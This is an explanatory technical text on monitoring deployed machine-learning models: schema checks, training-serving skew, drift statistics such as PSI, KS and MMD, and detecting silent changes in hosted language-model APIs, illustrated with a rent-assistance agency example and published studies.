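Data checks that block retraining too often leave stale models in service, but checks that block it too seldom allow models trained on corrupted data into service. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and Gyllstrom, 2023) describes this trade-off at Meta, where pipelines retrain models on each new portion of data.

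### Checking data against a schema

A schema is a written list of what each column of the data should look like. Google built a validation system around one, which Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, describe as part of the company's machine learning platform, TFX. A public version is called TensorFlow Data Validation, or TFDV. The schema covers four basic properties, shown here with rules the rent-assistance agency might write:

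| Property | Example rule | Fault that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | At least 99% of rows contain an income | A failed connection leaves incomes empty |
| Type | Household size is a whole number | A date lands in the wrong column |
| Domain | Employment status is one of six listed terms | The register renames "self-employed" |
| Value count | Each household has exactly one current income | A faulty join attaches two incomes to one household |

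Writing such rules by hand for hundreds of columns is tedious, so the system infers a first schema from a batch of data, and an engineer corrects and approves it. Without this review, a schema inferred from faulty data could treat the faults as normal. When a later batch breaks a rule, the engineer must decide whether the data are wrong and need repair, or the world has changed (say, through a new legal category of employment) and the schema needs an update. Breck and colleagues suggest writing down expectations before looking at the statistics, because seeing the numbers first can anchor one's judgment.

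Some faults break a rule within a single batch, but others show up only in comparison with an earlier batch. Tu, He and colleagues (2023), in *Auto-Validate by-History*, put the distinction in symbols. A single-batch check requires a statistic M of a column C to lie between two limits, and a between-batch check does the same for a statistic that compares C with an earlier column C′:

θ_low ≤ M(C) ≤ θ_high  and  θ_low ≤ M(C, C′) ≤ θ_high

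One such comparison in TFDV is the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change in the share of any single value. If the share of self-employed applicants rises from 12% to 15% and no other share changes by more, the distance is 0.03. Google preferred this measure to the chi-squared test, in which even trivial differences become statistically significant when batches are large.

A change of units shows why a system needs both types of check. Tu and colleagues describe an incident in Google's search ranking in which a program began to record the age of web documents in hours instead of days, so a 30-day-old document had a recorded age of 720. A range check catches a change of units if the conversion factor is large compared with the normal spread of values. Film trailers last between 30 and 300 seconds, so a switch to milliseconds puts every value out of range. But if monthly incomes between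 400 and 4,000 are replaced by weekly incomes, the new values lie between roughly 100 and 1,000, and many of them are still within the monthly range. Comparing the average with last week's would reveal this switch.

### Training-serving skew

Even correct source data can reach the model in the wrong form. Training-serving skew arises when a system computes the same input differently in training and in live use, often because engineers write the calculation twice, once in flexible but slow code for experiments and once in fast code for the live service. In the agency's case, an analyst's training script might average a household's income over twelve months while the live program takes the latest month. Both numbers are valid incomes, so both pass every schema rule.

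According to Breck and colleagues, the most direct test is to log a sample of live inputs with identifiers and compare each with the value that the training code computes for the same case. The two should be identical, so teams can count how many inputs differ and how many cases are affected. Comparing only the averages, extremes and share of missing values takes less work, but it can miss errors that cancel out, such as incomes for seasonal workers that are too high in summer and too low in winter.

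Google's example shows how an error can spread from live use into training. An engineer reorganises some code in a live service and accidentally sets one integer feature to −1 for part of the traffic. The model tolerates odd inputs, so the service keeps running, but its predictions for that traffic get worse. The pipeline then logs the live inputs, joins them with the outcomes and uses them as the next day's training data. The training code accepts −1 as an ordinary integer, so the next model learns from the corrupted values, and the error persists in each new batch until somebody finds it.

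A rule that the feature can't be negative would stop the corrupted inputs on the first day. Comparing live data with training data would also work on the first day, but once the corrupted inputs have entered the training data, the two sets agree again. The reference batch therefore has to come from a period that somebody has checked.

By 2019, hundreds of product teams at Google were using the validation system to check several petabytes of data a day. Zinkevich and colleagues credit it with catching errors early, improving models and saving hours of debugging. Tu and colleagues recount that fixing a single data fault in the recommendations of Google's app store raised the installation rate by 2%. This example was chosen because the gain was large, so it doesn't show how much a typical data check helps.

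### The seven monitoring tests

The ML Test Score contains 28 tests, seven each for data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four area totals, so excellent testing before release cannot make up for a lack of monitoring.

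| Monitoring test | What it would mean for the rent-assistance agency |
|---|---|
| 1. Changes in dependencies trigger a notice | The register's staff announce new income definitions in advance |
| 2. Inputs satisfy the data invariants | Each load passes the schema checks |
| 3. Training and serving compute the same values | Logged live inputs match the training code's values |
| 4. Models are not too stale | The model's age stays below the limit from the curve |
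| 5. The model is numerically stable | No infinite or undefined numbers appear in training |
| 6. Computing performance has not worsened | Scoring stays fast and memory use stays normal |
| 7. Prediction quality has not worsened on live data | Caseworkers' assessments still agree with the predictions |

The seventh test may have to wait for true outcomes, as Breck and colleagues concede.

Interviews with 36 Google teams found that no test on the list was in use at more than 80% of them, although most tests had some use at half the teams or more. The interviewers describe the test for training-serving skew as perhaps the most important and the least implemented, partly because it is difficult. Several teams had assumed that the larger team supplying their data would notice any problem, and others relied on the larger service that displayed their results to do so. But a supplier may have no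 reason to care about a value that is vital to one small customer, and a small team's errors can be hard to see among the normal variation of a big service. One team discovered during its interview that it could not tell whether its worldwide service was giving poor predictions in a single country.

The survey dates from 2017 and covers only Google, a company with unusually good tools, so it can't show how common these gaps are elsewhere. But if teams at Google skipped the skew test because it was hard, a city agency with two engineers has even more reason to skip it.

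### Declarative tests and their false alarms

Amazon's Deequ library applies software unit testing to data. An engineer declares what must be true of a dataset, and the library checks it efficiently, even across billions of rows. In *Deequ*, Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts clicks on film trailers. Every row must have a film identifier, every genre must have occurred in the training data, and every duration must be a whole number from 30 to 300. The lower limit also catches missing durations that a program has filled with zeros. If a batch fails, the pipeline can quarantine it and alert an engineer.

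Deequ and TFDV can both suggest constraints from a sample, but a sample contains only the values that have occurred so far. *Auto-Validate (2021)* gives the example of a date column, where a pattern that fits the existing dates too closely will reject "Apr 01 2019" when April comes. A better pattern is three letters, then two digits, then four digits, which accepts future dates but also accepts an invalid month such as "Abc".

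Tu and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, set limits for data checks using a pipeline's past runs. If every past run produced 50 rows, one for each US state, a run with ten rows is almost certainly broken. Where a number grows steadily, such as daily visits to a website, their method checks the change from one run to the next. The user sets a maximum false alarm rate, for example 0.01%, and the method searches for constraints that catch as many faults as possible within that rate. It estimates what each constraint would catch by artificially corrupting the data in 60 ways.

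The limits come from standard results in probability. Chebyshev's inequality, for instance, holds for any distribution with a finite variance:

P(|M − μ| ≥ kσ) ≤ 1/k²

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the statistic M. Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 0.01% this way requires k = 100, a limit so wide that only gross faults cross it. If M is known to be normally distributed, about 3.9 standard deviations are enough. Low rates matter because there are so many checks. One check a day on each of 2,000 columns produces 20 false alarms a day at a 1% rate, but only one every five days at 0.01%.

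The method outperformed more than 20 alternatives on 2,000 columns from Microsoft's production pipelines. Deequ and TFDV raised few false alarms on these columns but missed many faults. Shankar and colleagues report that Meta's method, GATE, which compares summaries of successive data portions, improved precision (the share of alarms that are justified) by a factor of 2.1 on average on Instagram data.

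Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) got nearly the opposite result for Deequ in *PrismaDV*. Their system uses a language model to read the program that will consume the data, infer the program's assumptions about the data and write constraints based on them. In one of their examples, a program emails discounts to customers with completed bookings, so it needs an address only for those customers. They tested the system on 60 programs, with 25 damaged batches for each. The damage affected the program in 673 of these 1,500 cases and had no effect in the other 827.

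| | False alarms among 827 safe cases | Misses among 673 harmful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Deequ | 693 (84%) | 113 (17%) |
| TFDV | 475 (57%) | 217 (32%) |
| GPT-5, one prompt without examples | 752 (91%) | 12 (2%) |
| PrismaDV with GPT-5 | 112 (14%) | 305 (45%) |
| PrismaDV with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 230 (28%) | 195 (29%) |

The conflict with the Microsoft study arises largely because the two studies define false alarms differently. Tu and colleagues counted alarms on ordinary production data, which they had reason to think were sound. Chen and colleagues counted alarms on data that were damaged in ways that didn't matter to the program using them. An engineer responsible for the whole database may want all the alarms about such damage, even if an engineer responsible for one program may prefer not to get them.

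PrismaDV with GPT-5 also missed almost half of the harmful cases. A missed fault can lead to a wrongful refusal, so it may be better for the agency to spend an afternoon on a false alarm than to miss a fault. A language model largely wrote the programs in this test and built them around explicit assumptions, so old government software may be harder to read.

### When a supplier changes something upstream

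A source can change what its values mean without any of them looking unusual. For example, the register might start to record income after tax instead of before. To deal with such changes, Breck and colleagues recommend subscribing to every supplier's announcements and making sure that each supplier knows who uses its data.

That remedy is weaker when the supplier is a company hosting a language model. Suppose the agency pays for such a model to read incomes from scanned payslips. The agency sends each image to a fixed address (an endpoint) under a fixed model name, but it can't inspect the model that processes it.

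Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 such endpoints at ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to its possible first words (strictly tokens, which can be parts of words). These fluctuate even when nothing has changed, so the method averages them over 24 hours and compares adjacent periods:

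S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average log probabilities of token i in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens observed. The researchers flagged a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks and zero at OpenAI, across 19 endpoints. Of the 37, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where customers might have expected the most stability. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these said it makes changes regularly. Most of the 37 therefore remain unconfirmed, and some may have been changes to the hardware or software around the same model. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per endpoint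 at GPT-4.1 prices, but only 23% of the endpoints tested on one large marketplace disclosed the probabilities.

A later method needs only the output text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, look for prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to come first in the output. With randomness set to its minimum, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the words stops appearing. Over 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, they found eight lasting changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which on January 29 had begun redirecting requests made under the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. *You've Changed* (2025) uses a simpler method, comparing larger samples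 of generated text from different dates with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It also suggests that developers share the cost through community-run observatories.

A model's responses can also get worse when the model itself is unchanged. Willison recalls in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has said it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. Yet in August 2025 a faulty update to the software that runs the model lowered the quality of some Opus 4.1 responses for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces that summer's complaints to three overlapping bugs. One, a routing error, sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16%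 in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. User reports revealed the problem, which Anthropic's evaluations had missed, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The agency would face the same difficulty with a daily test on 100 payslips whose incomes it already knows. Suppose the model normally misreads 5% of payslips, but 20% of those sent to the wrong server. If 16% are sent there, the overall error rate rises to 7.4%. The test would then find about seven errors instead of five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

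Complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming tool, led to a similar inquiry in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three causes: a lower default setting for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to be brief. The instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. None of the three affected the interface that developers use to call the model directly, so a monitor that probed that interface would have missed the decline that users of the tool saw. Customers therefore have to test the product itself, with the settings they use.

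### Values that are valid, recent and wrong

If a clerk types a household's monthly income of 1,900 as 1,090, the error can determine the outcome of its case. Checks may still miss it, because the record is recent and complete, and the income has the right type and an ordinary value. In Tu and colleagues' experiments with artificial faults, randomly altered characters were among the hardest to detect in both numbers and text, because a few wrong digits may not shift a column's distribution.

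Rules that compare several fields catch some of these errors. An annual income should be close to the sum of the twelve monthly incomes, and a person recorded as unemployed should not have a current wage. But these rules miss the error if the register has attached a neighbour's complete record to the household, because all the fields agree with one another.

To find such an error, the agency needs evidence from outside the register, such as a payslip, a call to the employer or the applicant's own objection. It can't verify every record this way, but it can verify a random sample. If 5% of records are wrong, checking 60 gives about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one error. The sample lets the agency estimate how many records are wrong. To find the errors outside the sample, it depends largely on applicants, who can object only if the agency shows them the income it used.

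## How does a monitor detect that the population has changed?

The rent-assistance agency's 90% guarantee can fail because different people are applying, even if every record in the income register is fresh and correct. This change is rarely visible in individual applications. If the share of pensioners doubles, for example, each new pensioner still resembles the pensioners in the old data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes single-case tests, which look for unusual inputs, from window tests, which compare a batch of recent cases with the reference data. Detecting a new mix of familiar cases, such as a larger share of pensioners, requires a window test.

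The comparison can be made without knowing the true outcomes. Baier and Dragiev (2021), in *Challenges in Live Monitoring of Machine Learning Systems*, use it in payment risk prediction, where it takes a long time to learn who has paid. The comparison is often a two-sample test, which assumes that both sets of cases come from the same distribution. The test calculates a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one under that assumption. The monitor reports a shift if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%.

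### Choosing the window and the reference

A short window reacts quickly but is noisy. If half of all applicants have low incomes, that share varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points in a day's 400 applications, and 1.1 points in a week's 2,000. A long window is steadier but dilutes recent changes. If leaflets raise the low-income share from 50% to 62% on a Monday, a one-week window will show 62% by the end of the week, but a twelve-week window will show only 51%.

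This dilution can hide a shift even during a pandemic. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they treated the COVID-19 period as a single block, but with a 14-day rolling window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

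When there are few cases, the monitor has to wait for more. *SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues) suggests collecting a buffer of cases before comparing them, and asking a person to take over if the difference is large. A small office that receives 40 applications a week would need almost a year to fill the window that the agency fills in one week.

The reference can be fixed or moving. A fixed reference, such as last year's assessed cases, shows how far the population has moved from the one the guarantee was derived for. But after a lasting change, even a harmless one, the alarm will continue until somebody updates the reference. A moving reference, such as the previous week, reveals sudden changes but misses slow ones. If the low-income share rises by a quarter of a percentage point each week, it will be 13 points higher after a year, but no weekly rise will stand out from the chance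 variation of about 1.6 points between two weeks. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) freezes the reference for this reason, which requires an initial calibration period.

A monitor with a moving reference also flags a return to normal as a change. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) compared chest X-rays from two moving 30-day periods, 30 days apart. The monitor detected the arrival of COVID-19 patients and later, with some delay, the end of the first wave.

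The agency should use the calibration cases as a fixed reference, because the theorem behind its 90% guarantee requires new cases to be exchangeable with them. It can add a moving reference to identify when sudden changes happened. If students always apply in September, it can also compare each September with the previous one.

### One change, several measures

Suppose the agency sorts applicants into three income bands. In the reference data, 50% are in the bottom band, 30% in the middle and 20% at the top. After the agency introduces an online form, the live shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Let qⱼ be the reference share of band j, pⱼ its live share and n the number of live cases.

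The simplest measure is the largest difference in shares:

max |pⱼ − qⱼ| = 0.10

The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to monitor credit models, weights each difference by the logarithm of the ratio of the shares:

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) · ln(pⱼ / qⱼ) = 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063

The top band contributes almost twice as much as the bottom one, because ten points are a larger change relative to 20% than to 50%. If a band is empty in one of the two datasets, the PSI is infinite.

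The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_live(x) − F_ref(x)| = 0.10

Here F(x) is the share of applicants with incomes up to x. The KS test uses raw incomes rather than bands, and it adds up small changes in the same direction. If the shares in four income bands change from 25% each to 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, the largest change in any band's share is 0.05, but the KS statistic is 0.10. The test needs values with a natural order, so it does not suit a feature such as whether people applied online, by phone or in person.

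The chi-squared statistic also takes the number of cases into account:

χ² = n · Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ)² / qⱼ = 0.07 · n

This version treats the reference shares as exactly known. With three bands, the statistic exceeds 5.99 by chance in 5% of samples and 9.21 in 1% (Scribbr, *Chi square table*, 2022).

| | 100 live cases | 10,000 live cases |
|---|---|---|
| Largest difference in shares | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| PSI | 0.063 | 0.063 |
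| KS statistic | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared statistic | 7 | 700 |
| p-value of the chi-squared test | 3% | practically zero |
| 95% margin for the top band's 30% | ± 9 points | ± 0.9 points |

The first three rows measure the size of the change in the sample, and the last three show how strong the evidence is and how precisely the agency knows that size. A ten-point change could be due to chance in a sample of 100 cases, but the same change is almost certainly real in a sample of 10,000.

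In large datasets, a chi-squared test detects changes too small to matter. With a million applicants, moving 0.1% of them from the bottom band to the top produces a statistic of 7. This is why Zinkevich and colleagues at Google preferred to measure the largest difference in any one category's share. The KS test has the same weakness as the chi-squared test. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose share of male customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. With 100,000 customers, the p-value is 0.15%.

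The largest difference has the opposite weakness, because it does not account for chance. With 100 cases, chance alone can easily produce a five-point difference in the bottom band. To show whether a change is real and whether it is big enough to matter, an agency has to report the change's size with a margin of error. That margin assumes that the cases are independent. If a charity submits fifty similar applications at once, they provide less evidence than fifty separate ones.

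### Where the limits of 0.10 and 0.25 come from

By custom, a PSI below 0.10 means no substantial change, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean that the bank has to rebuild its model. The agency's 0.063 would count as no substantial change. In *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace these limits to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring, where he gave them in an example without formulating a statistical hypothesis. By 1948, Harold Jeffreys had already introduced the measure of divergence on which the PSI is based. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use the limits without reference to the rates of false alarms and missed changes.

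Those rates depend heavily on the number of cases, n. If the population has not changed, n times the PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, whose average is the number of groups minus one. With ten groups and 50 cases, the PSI therefore averages about 0.18 in a stable population and exceeds about 0.34 in 5% of samples. With three groups and 10,000 cases, the value exceeded in 5% of samples is 0.0006.

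Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several settings and counted how often the PSI reached 0.25:

| Live cases | No change, 5 groups | No change, 10 groups | True PSI of 0.1, 5 groups | True PSI of 0.1, 10 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

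They count the bottom row as a failure to detect a moderate shift. That seems harsh, since on Lewis's scale a value of 0.1 calls for investigation, not a new model. The top row is the more serious problem because a small lender would rebuild a sound model in almost a quarter of its reviews.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) found the same weakness in simulated daily monitoring. He drew 30 daily batches from an unchanging dataset of American adults and counted the days with a false alarm, using ten bins and a PSI limit of 0.2. There were false alarms on all 30 days with 50 people a day, on about 12 days with 150, on fewer than two with 200, and on none in the tabulated results for 300 or more.

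A bank can replace the fixed limit with one that fits its sample size. In a simple method described by Du Pisanie and colleagues, the bank draws many artificial samples of that size from the reference shares, computes the PSI of each, and sets the limit at the value that only 5% exceed. This controls false alarms in small samples but makes the PSI as oversensitive as the chi-squared test in large ones.

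They therefore also propose measures of size that are easier to interpret. The overlap, Σ min(pⱼ, qⱼ), is 0.90 for the agency, meaning that 90% of applicants would fit either distribution. Their weighted effect size is 0.15, above the 0.1 at which they consider a change practically significant. So one rule of thumb passes the agency's shift and another flags it, and neither accounts for how the agency uses the incomes.

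Potgieter and colleagues instead test whether any group's share has moved by more than a tolerance δ, with a second, higher tolerance for rebuilding the model. In principle, this separates the size of a change from the strength of the evidence for it. But their recommended δ shrinks as the sample grows, from 4 percentage points with 50 borrowers in five groups to 0.15 points with 10,000 borrowers in twenty. A shift of 0.15 points is unlikely to matter to many lenders, so the user still has to decide how much change is tolerable.

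### Changes in how features combine

A monitor that tests each feature separately can miss a large change. Suppose the agency records whether a household has a low income and whether it is large:

| | Reference data | Live data |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, large household | 25% | 40% |
| Low income, small household | 25% | 10% |
| Higher income, large household | 25% | 10% |
| Higher income, small household | 25% | 40% |

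In both columns, half the households have low incomes and half are large, so any test on a single feature finds no change. But the share of households that are both large and low-income, the group likely to need the most help, has risen from a quarter to two-fifths.

The agency can compare all four combinations of two yes-or-no features, but thirty such features have over a billion combinations, most of which contain no cases, so it needs a method that compares whole cases.

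**Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD)** compares how similar cases are within and between the two datasets:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are different reference cases, y and y′ are different live cases, and k is a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two cases. In the example, let k be 1 for households with the same combination and 0 otherwise. Two reference households match with probability 0.25, two live households with probability 0.34, and one of each with probability 0.25. So MMD² = 0.25 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.09. If the distributions were identical, it would be zero on average.

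For numerical data, a common kernel falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as two cases get further apart. With a suitable kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To get a p-value, the monitor shuffles the labels "old" and "new" many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an MMD at least as large as the real one.

**A classifier** can also detect the change. The agency takes equal numbers of old and new cases, trains a model on half of them to predict which are new, and tests it on the other half. If nothing has changed, the model will be right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. In the household example, the best rule is to predict "new" for large low-income and small higher-income households, which is right 65% of the time. With 1,000 test cases, chance alone would hardly ever produce more than 55%.

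The classifier also has to be flexible enough to detect the change. A model that only adds up separate effects of income and household size would stay at 50% here. Unlike the other methods, a good classifier also gives investigators a ranked list of the cases that look most typical of the new data.

Methods that compare whole cases can miss shifts that tests of single features detect. In a second experiment, Singh gradually shifted one of 14 features, age, by 5 to 20 years. The KS test detected the shift on up to 90% of the affected days, the classifier on up to 46%, and MMD on almost none. He attributes the failure of MMD to its default kernel settings. His classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up the separate effects of the features. He also reports that the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of features tested, greatly reduced false alarms,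 but the counts in his tables are the same with and without it.

The correction does address a real problem, because a monitor that tests 14 independent features at the 5% level has a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. Repeating the tests every week adds more false alarms.

*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison at Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The researchers inserted artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows and tried to detect them with five methods. A fast approximation of MMD did best. When the changes were strong, it flagged 80.4% of the affected parts of the data and 3.2% of the unaffected parts. When the researchers altered fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes, neither MMD nor the next-best method was reliable.

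Separate KS tests on each column flagged everything, whether or not it had changed. This happened because some columns resemble identification numbers, combined with how the researchers had sampled the two datasets. The agency would make a similar mistake if it monitored application numbers, which rise every week. The Trendyol table contained no real outcomes, so the researchers made an artificial one and included it in the comparison. Their results therefore do not show how well MMD would work on inputs alone.

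### Monitoring the model's outputs

A model reduces each case to a few numbers, such as the probabilities of the three need bands. Comparing these outputs is easier than comparing hundreds of inputs, and it concentrates on the features that affect decisions. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested this idea on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of objects and animals. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the images, for instance by adding noise or rotating them, or removed images of one class. Then they measured how often each method detected the change at the 5% level:

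| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on the raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| MMD on compressed images | 20% | 43% | 61% | not tested |

Testing the model's outputs gave the best results overall, which surprised Rabanser and colleagues. They were also surprised that separate tests did about as well as MMD. These results are averages, and detection rates varied widely with the size of the change. With 100 images, the tests on outputs detected 82% of large changes and 14% of small ones. The researchers simulated all of these changes, so the figures are more useful for ranking the methods than for predicting detection rates in an office or a hospital.

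If the change is a label shift, the outputs also reveal how far the true outcomes have moved. In the simplified rent example, let the model predict high need for every low-income household. In the reference data, it does so for 80% of households in high need and 20% of the others. If s is the unknown share of live applicants in high need, the model should predict high need for a share of

0.8 · s + 0.2 · (1 − s)

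After the charity begins its referrals, the model predicts high need for 62% of applicants. Solving 0.2 + 0.6 · s = 0.62 gives s = 0.70, which is correct, and the agency has not had to assess a single new case. With several outcomes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations:

μ = C · s, and therefore s = C⁻¹ · μ

Here μ lists the shares of live cases for which the model predicts each outcome, s lists the true shares, and C is the confusion matrix, which contains the probability of each prediction given each true outcome. C must be invertible. If the model predicted high need equally often for both kinds of household, its predictions would contain no information about s. A weak model also magnifies noise. With rates of 55% and 45% instead of 80% and 20%, an error of one percentage point in the observed share would become an error of ten points in the estimate.

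The estimate is reliable only if the change is a label shift. The leaflets cause a covariate shift. After them, the model also predicts high need for 62% of applicants, so the formula again gives 70%, but the true share is 57%. When rents rise, the predictions do not change, so the formula still gives 50%, but the true share is 65%.

### Experiments with hospital data

Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, near Toronto. They tested a model for detecting 14 findings. Besides studying the natural shift during COVID-19, they created artificial shifts by replacing part of a 4,000-image sample with images from one group of patients. They applied MMD to compressed images together with the model's outputs.

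Sensitivity varied widely between groups. The monitor detected an addition of patients aged 18 to 35 at 5%, but an addition of patients over 65 only at 30%. Kore and colleagues could not fully explain this. Younger patients were only 6% of the original population and older ones 62%, so adding younger patients changes the mix more than adding the same number of older ones. But between inpatients and outpatients, the monitor was more sensitive to the more common group. Sensitivity also depended on the number of images. The monitor detected a 40% addition of men with 4,000 images, which a small clinic might take months to collect, but with 500 it did not detect even the largest addition tested.

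Subasri and colleagues also used MMD, applying it only to the model's outputs. Their monitor detected shifts towards younger patients and towards patients admitted from nursing homes or other acute care institutions. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. It detected no shift between the sexes, or when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test for troponin.

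The direction of a shift also mattered. A model trained at academic hospitals transferred to community hospitals without a detected shift, but a model trained at community hospitals did not transfer to academic hospitals. Monitoring outputs can reveal this asymmetry because each model responds to different features, whereas a single distance between the two populations would be the same in both directions.

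The two studies share several authors and some hospitals, so they are not fully independent. Both suggest that a team should test its monitor on artificial shifts created from its own data before relying on it, since neither the group nor the number of cases needed is easy to predict.

### Groups that overall figures hide

Suppose 5% of the agency's applicants, 100 a week, belong to a small minority, and the low-income share in that group jumps from 50% to 80% after a local factory closes. The overall share rises only from 50% to 51.5%. Among 2,000 applicants, this gives a chi-squared statistic of 1.8, far below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level with two categories, so the agency would miss the change. If it tested the group separately, the statistic would be 36, and it would almost certainly detect the change.

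Changes can also cancel each other out. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a bank in which a change in one attribute lowers customers' predicted risk and a change in another raises it. The average predicted risk stays the same, so an analyst who looks only at the average will wrongly conclude that the population is stable.

In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) used a collection of 130,486 retinal images to train a model to detect diabetic eye disease. The model found 79% of the patients who needed a referral in the Indian group, but only 50% in the Native American group. A clinic serving mainly Native American patients would get much worse results than the overall test suggested because its mix of patients differs, even though each patient resembles someone in the test data.

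They then simulated such clinics and compared three monitors. A trained classifier did best. With 1,000 images, it detected changes in image quality or in the presence of other eye diseases every time. It was also the only method to detect a shift towards one sex, which people cannot see in retinal images, but it needed 30,000 training images to do so in 79% of trials. Shifts towards rare ethnic groups were easy to detect, but two of the three methods missed a shift towards Latin American patients, who already made up most of the data.

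If the agency records group membership, it can test each group separately, but this requires more tests and leaves smaller samples for each. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) warn in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that averages can also conceal losses of accuracy. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) presents a framework for finding the groups with large losses and testing whether changed inputs or changed outcomes explain them.

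### Real changes that do no harm

Rabanser and colleagues found an unexpected shift between the official training and test images of the handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The p-value was below one in a billion, but the shift did not noticeably affect the model's accuracy.

The COVID-19 shift in Kore and colleagues' X-rays barely changed the model's overall ability to rank patients with a finding above those without it. They conclude that monitoring performance is a poor way to detect drift. An overseer could equally conclude that a drift alarm is a poor guide to whether performance has changed. Both conclusions are partly right, because performance on individual findings changed more than the average did. The labels used to measure performance also came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and a change in the patients could affect that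 software too.

Other detected shifts worsened model performance. Subasri and colleagues' study scored a model on how well it distinguished patients who die from patients who survive, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The shift linked to one of the blood tests lowered that score by 0.26 for diseases of the nervous system. In *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support*, sudden changes in the X-ray equipment, the patients' age or the hospital department triggered a KS test and lowered accuracy.

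*Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) proposes weighting each feature's drift by its importance to the model, so that a large change in a feature the model hardly uses counts for little. The weighted score is a better indicator of harm, but importance measured on the old data does not show whether the new cases are harder to predict.

For the shift in income bands, the agency can go further, because it knows how well its prediction sets worked in each band last year. Here are two possible records with the same overall coverage of 90%:

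| | Bottom band | Middle band | Top band | Coverage at 50/30/20% | Coverage at 40/30/30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets work best at the bottom | 94% | 90% | 80% | 90% | 88.6% |
| Sets work best at the top | 86% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 91.4% |

The PSI is 0.063 in both cases and the evidence for a shift is the same, but the agency breaks its promise to applicants in one case and does better than promised in the other. The calculation assumes that coverage within each band has stayed the same. The agency will need new assessments to find out whether the online form has also attracted a different kind of household within each band.

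## How can a monitor run continuously without piling up false alarms?

A test that compares a batch of applicants with the reference data controls the false alarm rate only for a single comparison. If the rent-assistance agency runs such a test every day at the 5% level, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year, the agency should expect about 18 false alarms even if the population never changes.

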